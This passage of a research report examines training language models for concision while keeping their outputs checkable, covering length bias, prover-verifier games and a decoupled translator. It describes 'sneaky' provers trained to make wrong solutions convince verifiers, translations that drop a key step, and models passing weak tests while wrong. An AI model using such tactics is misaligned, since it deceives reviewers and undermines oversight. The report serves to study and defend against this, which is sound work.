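There is good evidence that training makes chat answers longer than they need to be. In one setting studied by Singhal and colleagues, preference training more than doubled the average answer length, but reward barely rose among answers of the same length. The evidence is weaker for code, where studies disagree on whether agents write more unneeded code than people do. Several newer reward models give padded solutions lower scores, but default lengths still change from one model generation to the next, so a team can't assume the problem is fixed and has to measure its own model.

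Longer outputs clearly take longer to review when they contain more claims to check. There is little evidence that the extra length makes reviewers less accurate. Padding usually matters little because reviewers skim it, but extra claims matter even when skimmed, because the reviewer still approves them. The burden on reviewers is therefore a stronger reason to cut claims than to cut words.

The claim that training can remove the excess safely is the weakest of the four. In the experiment on reward bias substitution, a length penalty made a model much less accurate on open questions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record another case. In June 2025, the company withdrew a version of o4-mini that was meant to improve response length. The version had been in use for less than a week, and automatic monitoring had detected more flagged content. OpenAI doesn't explain the connection between the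 length change and the flagged content, or say whether responses had become longer or shorter.

Defenders of length training can reply that a fixed penalty is a crude way to shorten answers. FiMi-RM produced answers about a third shorter than ordinary training did, and those answers won more comparisons. But a win rate doesn't measure whether people can still find the errors in an answer, and none of the length-control methods in this report has been shown to preserve that ability.

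Researchers have mostly not tested whether a simpler remedy would work as well as training. In Zhu, Lim and Kan's study, asking models to preserve existing code cut the excess by a third without any training. Instructions can also do harm, as the one in Claude Code did, but Anthropic was able to withdraw it after four days. The best argument for training is that an instruction leaves the incentive to write more in place. But a team can remove that incentive by repairing the reward model so that it ignores length. This is a much smaller step than rewarding brevity, which gives the model an incentive to leave out evidence.

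The four premises together justify the repair for many chat models. They don't yet justify a reward for brevity.

### Four possible targets

A training reward could define "concision" in several ways, and a model could satisfy each without helping the reviewer. Suppose the model in the backup case has checked only one of the server's schedules. Its statement that no other job runs at 3:30 a.m. is then the weakest step in its argument for moving the backup to that time.

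| Target | How a backup reply could meet it without helping the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Fewer tokens | Leave out the statement about other jobs but still recommend 3:30 |
| Less excess over a minimal answer | Match the baseline's length, with confident assertions in place of the log lines |
| Fewer claims per decision | Replace several claims with "the server handled the clock change normally" |
| Higher reviewer accuracy in a fixed time | Open with "I have checked every point against the log" |

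Leaving out the statement about other jobs shortens the output by only ten words, but it removes the sentence most likely to make a reviewer open the other schedules. This makes the recommendation look stronger. A token count doesn't show whether a cut removed a sentence like this or a greeting.

Measuring how much longer a reply is than a minimal answer avoids penalizing the reply for evidence that the minimal answer also includes. But this measure compares only length, and someone has to write a minimal answer for every training task, so it suits evaluation better than training.

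Counting claims comes closer to measuring what takes up a reviewer's time, but it is hard to decide what counts as one claim. The sentence "The server handled the clock change normally" covers the two starts, the file names and the state of both copies, and it is harder to check than any of the statements it replaces. A model could also split one approval into seven, each with a single claim.

Reviewer accuracy is the measure closest to the actual goal, but when few replies are wrong, a model could raise the score just by making reviewers more trusting. To prevent this, a team can make half the replies wrong and score reviewers separately on how often they accept wrong replies and how often they reject correct ones. The remaining obstacle is the cost of reviewers' judgments, since training may need many thousands of them.

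### Training for checkability

One way to reduce that cost is to use a small model in place of the human reviewer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a large model to write solutions that a much weaker one could check. The large model is the prover and the small one the verifier. Their definition of checkability has two parts:

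- **Completeness:** the prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those that a similar prover writes to deceive it.

No real model meets either condition perfectly, so the training aims for an approximation. It used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers, half for the prover and half for the verifier. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round has four steps:

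1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones.
2. The prover receives problems with an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky, chosen at random.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the helpful prover for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convince it.
4. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models go back to their original weights for the next round.

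A trick that worked in one round is thus among the examples the next verifier learns from, and the sneaky prover has to find another. The main version of the reward compares the verifier's score for a solution with its average score for that batch of attempts. These invented scores show how it works:

| Solution | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | +2 | +2 | −2 |
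| Wrong but slightly convincing | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

A prover in the helpful role gets less reward for a correct solution that fails to convince the verifier than for a wrong one that is slightly convincing. Kirchner and colleagues chose this to give convincingness priority. A version that put correctness first trained less well, perhaps because the two provers quickly developed different styles and the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

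The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. The researchers also tested whether people benefited. They had 75 contractors judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or notes. The contractors made about 16,000 judgments of solutions from the starting model, the helpful provers from different rounds, and a model trained only to get correct answers. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each model.

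OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that training a model for correctness alone made the contractors who judged its solutions slower and less accurate. They made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimized solutions. With checkability training, their accuracy and speed improved from round to round and ended at about the same level as for the starting model, while the model became better at mathematics.

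Training for checkability improved accuracy only half as much as training for correctness did, a loss that the researchers call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at about 60% after checkability training and 80% after correctness training.

The verifier's size also matters. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute led to unstable training and degenerate solutions, while one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues didn't tune every setting for these sizes, so the size limits may differ for other models.

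The evidence on deliberately misleading solutions is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten contractors became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors over the rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or learning from earlier rounds may have affected the results.

### What happened to length

The checkability reward does not depend on length. When the model was trained only for correctness, its solutions became longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and they later became largely unintelligible. Accuracy eventually dropped sharply when solutions reached the maximum length. The researchers do not report the average length of the checkable solutions.

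OpenAI's published samples show that checkable solutions can be longer than the originals. One problem asks for the age of Shawna's father, given that he is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is three. The starting model solved it in two sentences. The model from the fifth round of checkability training used nine, some of which only restate the problem. A weak verifier may need steps that an adult reader doesn't, so training for checkability can add padding if the verifier is much weaker than the real reviewer.

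A token penalty would have favored the two-sentence solution. That would do no harm here, but on a harder problem a reviewer might need the omitted steps.

### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the prover lost accuracy because it had to work out its answer in the same solution that it had to make easy to check. They suggested letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to turn its work into a readable justification.

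Kim and Lee built such a system, which they call a decoupled prover-verifier game. They first trained a solver, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, solely to get correct answers, and then left it unchanged. A translator, trained from the same base model, rewrites the solver's work for a smaller verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer and make the solution convincing. In its sneaky role, it receives the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. As in the original game, the verifier learns from both roles.

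| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game, reproduced with the same base model | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game probably overstates the new method's advantage. Kim and Lee's ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, and they acknowledge that this may have caused part of the gap. Their reproduction also differs from the original in its models and training algorithm.

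The larger gap in the evidence is that no people judged the translations. Kim and Lee observe that they generally became shorter and better structured over the rounds, but one of their samples shows why that isn't enough. In it, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The untrained translator shows the whole calculation, including 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translation works out 42 and 126, then gives the answer 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation from the same round has the same two steps but gives the answer 126.

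Only the missing addition separates the right answer from the wrong one. Any adult can supply it here, but in a long financial calculation the reviewer might not notice that it was missing. Kim and Lee's faithfulness measure would not reveal the omission either, because it compares only the final answers.

Both methods also need training problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that training on many subjects will carry over to questions without known answers, but they tested only one set of fairly easy problems.

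### Answers, traces and work products

Delivered answers are the best candidates for concision training. A model can write the answer after it has finished reasoning, so making the answer easy to check need not make the reasoning worse. Removing any reward for padding is also least risky for delivered answers, provided the team protects sources, calculations and caveats.

The case for rewarding short reasoning traces is much weaker. Shorter traces usually save computing and waiting time, but the trace studies disagree on whether they still show what influenced the model. Kirchner and colleagues warn that any training pressure on a trace may limit accuracy and make a model more likely to hide its intent. Separating the solver from the translator avoids that pressure, but the translation is a new text written to justify an answer. Someone who wants to know how the model reached the answer still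 needs the original trace, so a team should keep both.

A work product with fewer lines can be harder to review. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of a sorting program whose code is efficient and compact but hard to follow. A model rewarded for short patches could write code like this, or stop adding tests. A better target is the number of unrequested changes, which a team can estimate by removing each block of code and checking whether required behaviour changes. Prover-verifier training might also work for code, with tests supplying the correct answers. But in Wen and colleagues' study, models learned to write programs that passed simple tests while still being wrong, so the tests would have to be much more thorough.

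### A short summary with evidence on request

Putting detail behind a link can also help a reviewer, if the visible summary covers what they need to make the decision. For the backup reply, the model might write that the clock change caused two runs, that both copies are intact, and that it hasn't checked whether other jobs run at 3:30. It would link each statement to the log line or setting that supports it, and the reviewer could open only the two links that matter most.

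The main weakness of this design is that the summary can misstate the full text. Suppose one summary in twenty leaves out a serious problem that the full text mentions, and reviewers open the full text for one reply in five, regardless of what the summary says. They would then miss the problem in 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%, of all replies. In practice they would probably miss more, because reviewers tend to open the full text when a summary looks worrying, and a summary that leaves out the problem looks fine.

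Software can reduce this risk by choosing some replies at random for full review. A second model can compare every summary with its full text and flag disagreements. A team can also plant contradictions between summaries and their full texts and measure how many its reviewers and the second model catch. Comparing only the conclusions isn't enough, because the translation in the library example had the right conclusion but lacked a step.

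A team could also train the model that writes the summaries. It would give one reviewer the summary and another the full text, and reward the model when both reach the correct decision. None of the studies covered here tested this, and the reward would need the same protection against overly trusting reviewers as any other reward based on reviewer accuracy.

### What developers' published rules say about length

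OpenAI already has a rule on length, although it isn't a rule for oversight. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, tells models to be "thorough but efficient" (OpenAI, 2025). It says responses should be long enough to inform the user, complete laborious tasks, and provide something usable at once, such as a whole email. Its reasons for shorter responses are token limits and the waste of users' time and developers' money on uninformative or redundant text. It also discourages repetition, excessive hedging and needless disclaimers.

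The Spec also treats some short answers as failures. When a user asks how many piano tuners there are in Chicago, the approved reply gives an estimate of about 100 and then the assumptions behind it. Giving the estimate alone counts as a violation. Under a separate rule, models should express uncertainty whenever it should affect what the user does. A length penalty might remove the caveats this rule protects.

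For spoken conversations, the Spec recommends a form of layered output. A user who asks what to consider when planning a birthday party, for example, should get a brief overview and an offer of more detail. This suits someone looking for ideas, but the Spec doesn't extend it to someone who has to approve work.

The length rule first appeared in the 2024 Model Spec, among the default behaviours. It is a guideline, so users and developers can override it. OpenAI has updated the Spec twice since October 2025, most recently in August 2026, and its summaries of those updates list no change to the rule. OpenAI also adjusts length directly, and its May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant was meant to produce fewer overly long responses. It reports overall scores in the mid-to-high 80s for later GPT-5 models on its tests of compliance with the Spec, but those scores don't show how well the models follow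 the length rule.

Anthropic uses a constitution, a long statement of the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models, at several stages of training. In the January 2026 announcement of the current version, Anthropic explains that it prefers giving reasons to giving rules, apart from a few firm limits. It doesn't mention length there, but it does ask Claude to put support for appropriate human oversight ahead of helpfulness when the two conflict. This suggests that Claude shouldn't leave out information an overseer needs in order to give a user a brief answer they like, though Anthropic doesn't state this rule there.

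### A decision procedure

A team that is considering training for brevity can rule it out at several points before it trains anything.

1. Decide which text is too long and who has to read it. If the aim is to save computing on reasoning traces, treat it as a cost decision and test monitorability. The remaining steps are for text that a reviewer reads.

2. Measure the excess over an answer that the reader could both use and check. If there is little excess, stop.

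3. Have an editor shorten a sample of outputs by hand without removing any evidence. Run the planted-error test on the original and edited versions. If reviewers are no faster and no more accurate with the edited ones, a trained model is unlikely to help them either, so stop.

4. Try the cheaper remedies: a reward that ignores length, instructions on what to keep and cut, evidence beside each claim, and a summary with details on request. Repeat the test. If one of them achieves most of the editor's improvement, use it.

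5. If none does, train for checkability, with a verifier whose ability is close enough to the reviewers' that the solutions suit them. Add a length term only if padding remains, and train a control version without that term.

6. Give outputs from both versions to the people who will approve the real work, with the same time limit. Make half the outputs wrong, using problems that both versions get wrong, and record false acceptances and false rejections separately.

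The team should stop training for brevity if reviewers accept a larger share of wrong outputs from the shortened model than from the control, even if reviews are quicker and reviewers prefer the shorter text. Suppose reviewers see 200 wrong outputs from each model and accept 60 from the control and 80 from the shortened model. The acceptance rate is 30% for the control and 40% for the shortened model, and the 95% interval for the increase is about 1 to 19 percentage points. That is enough evidence to stop. If reviewers instead accept 66 from the shortened model, the interval runs from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 12. The team then can't rule out a serious increase in accepted errors, and it should collect more reviews before using the shortened model.
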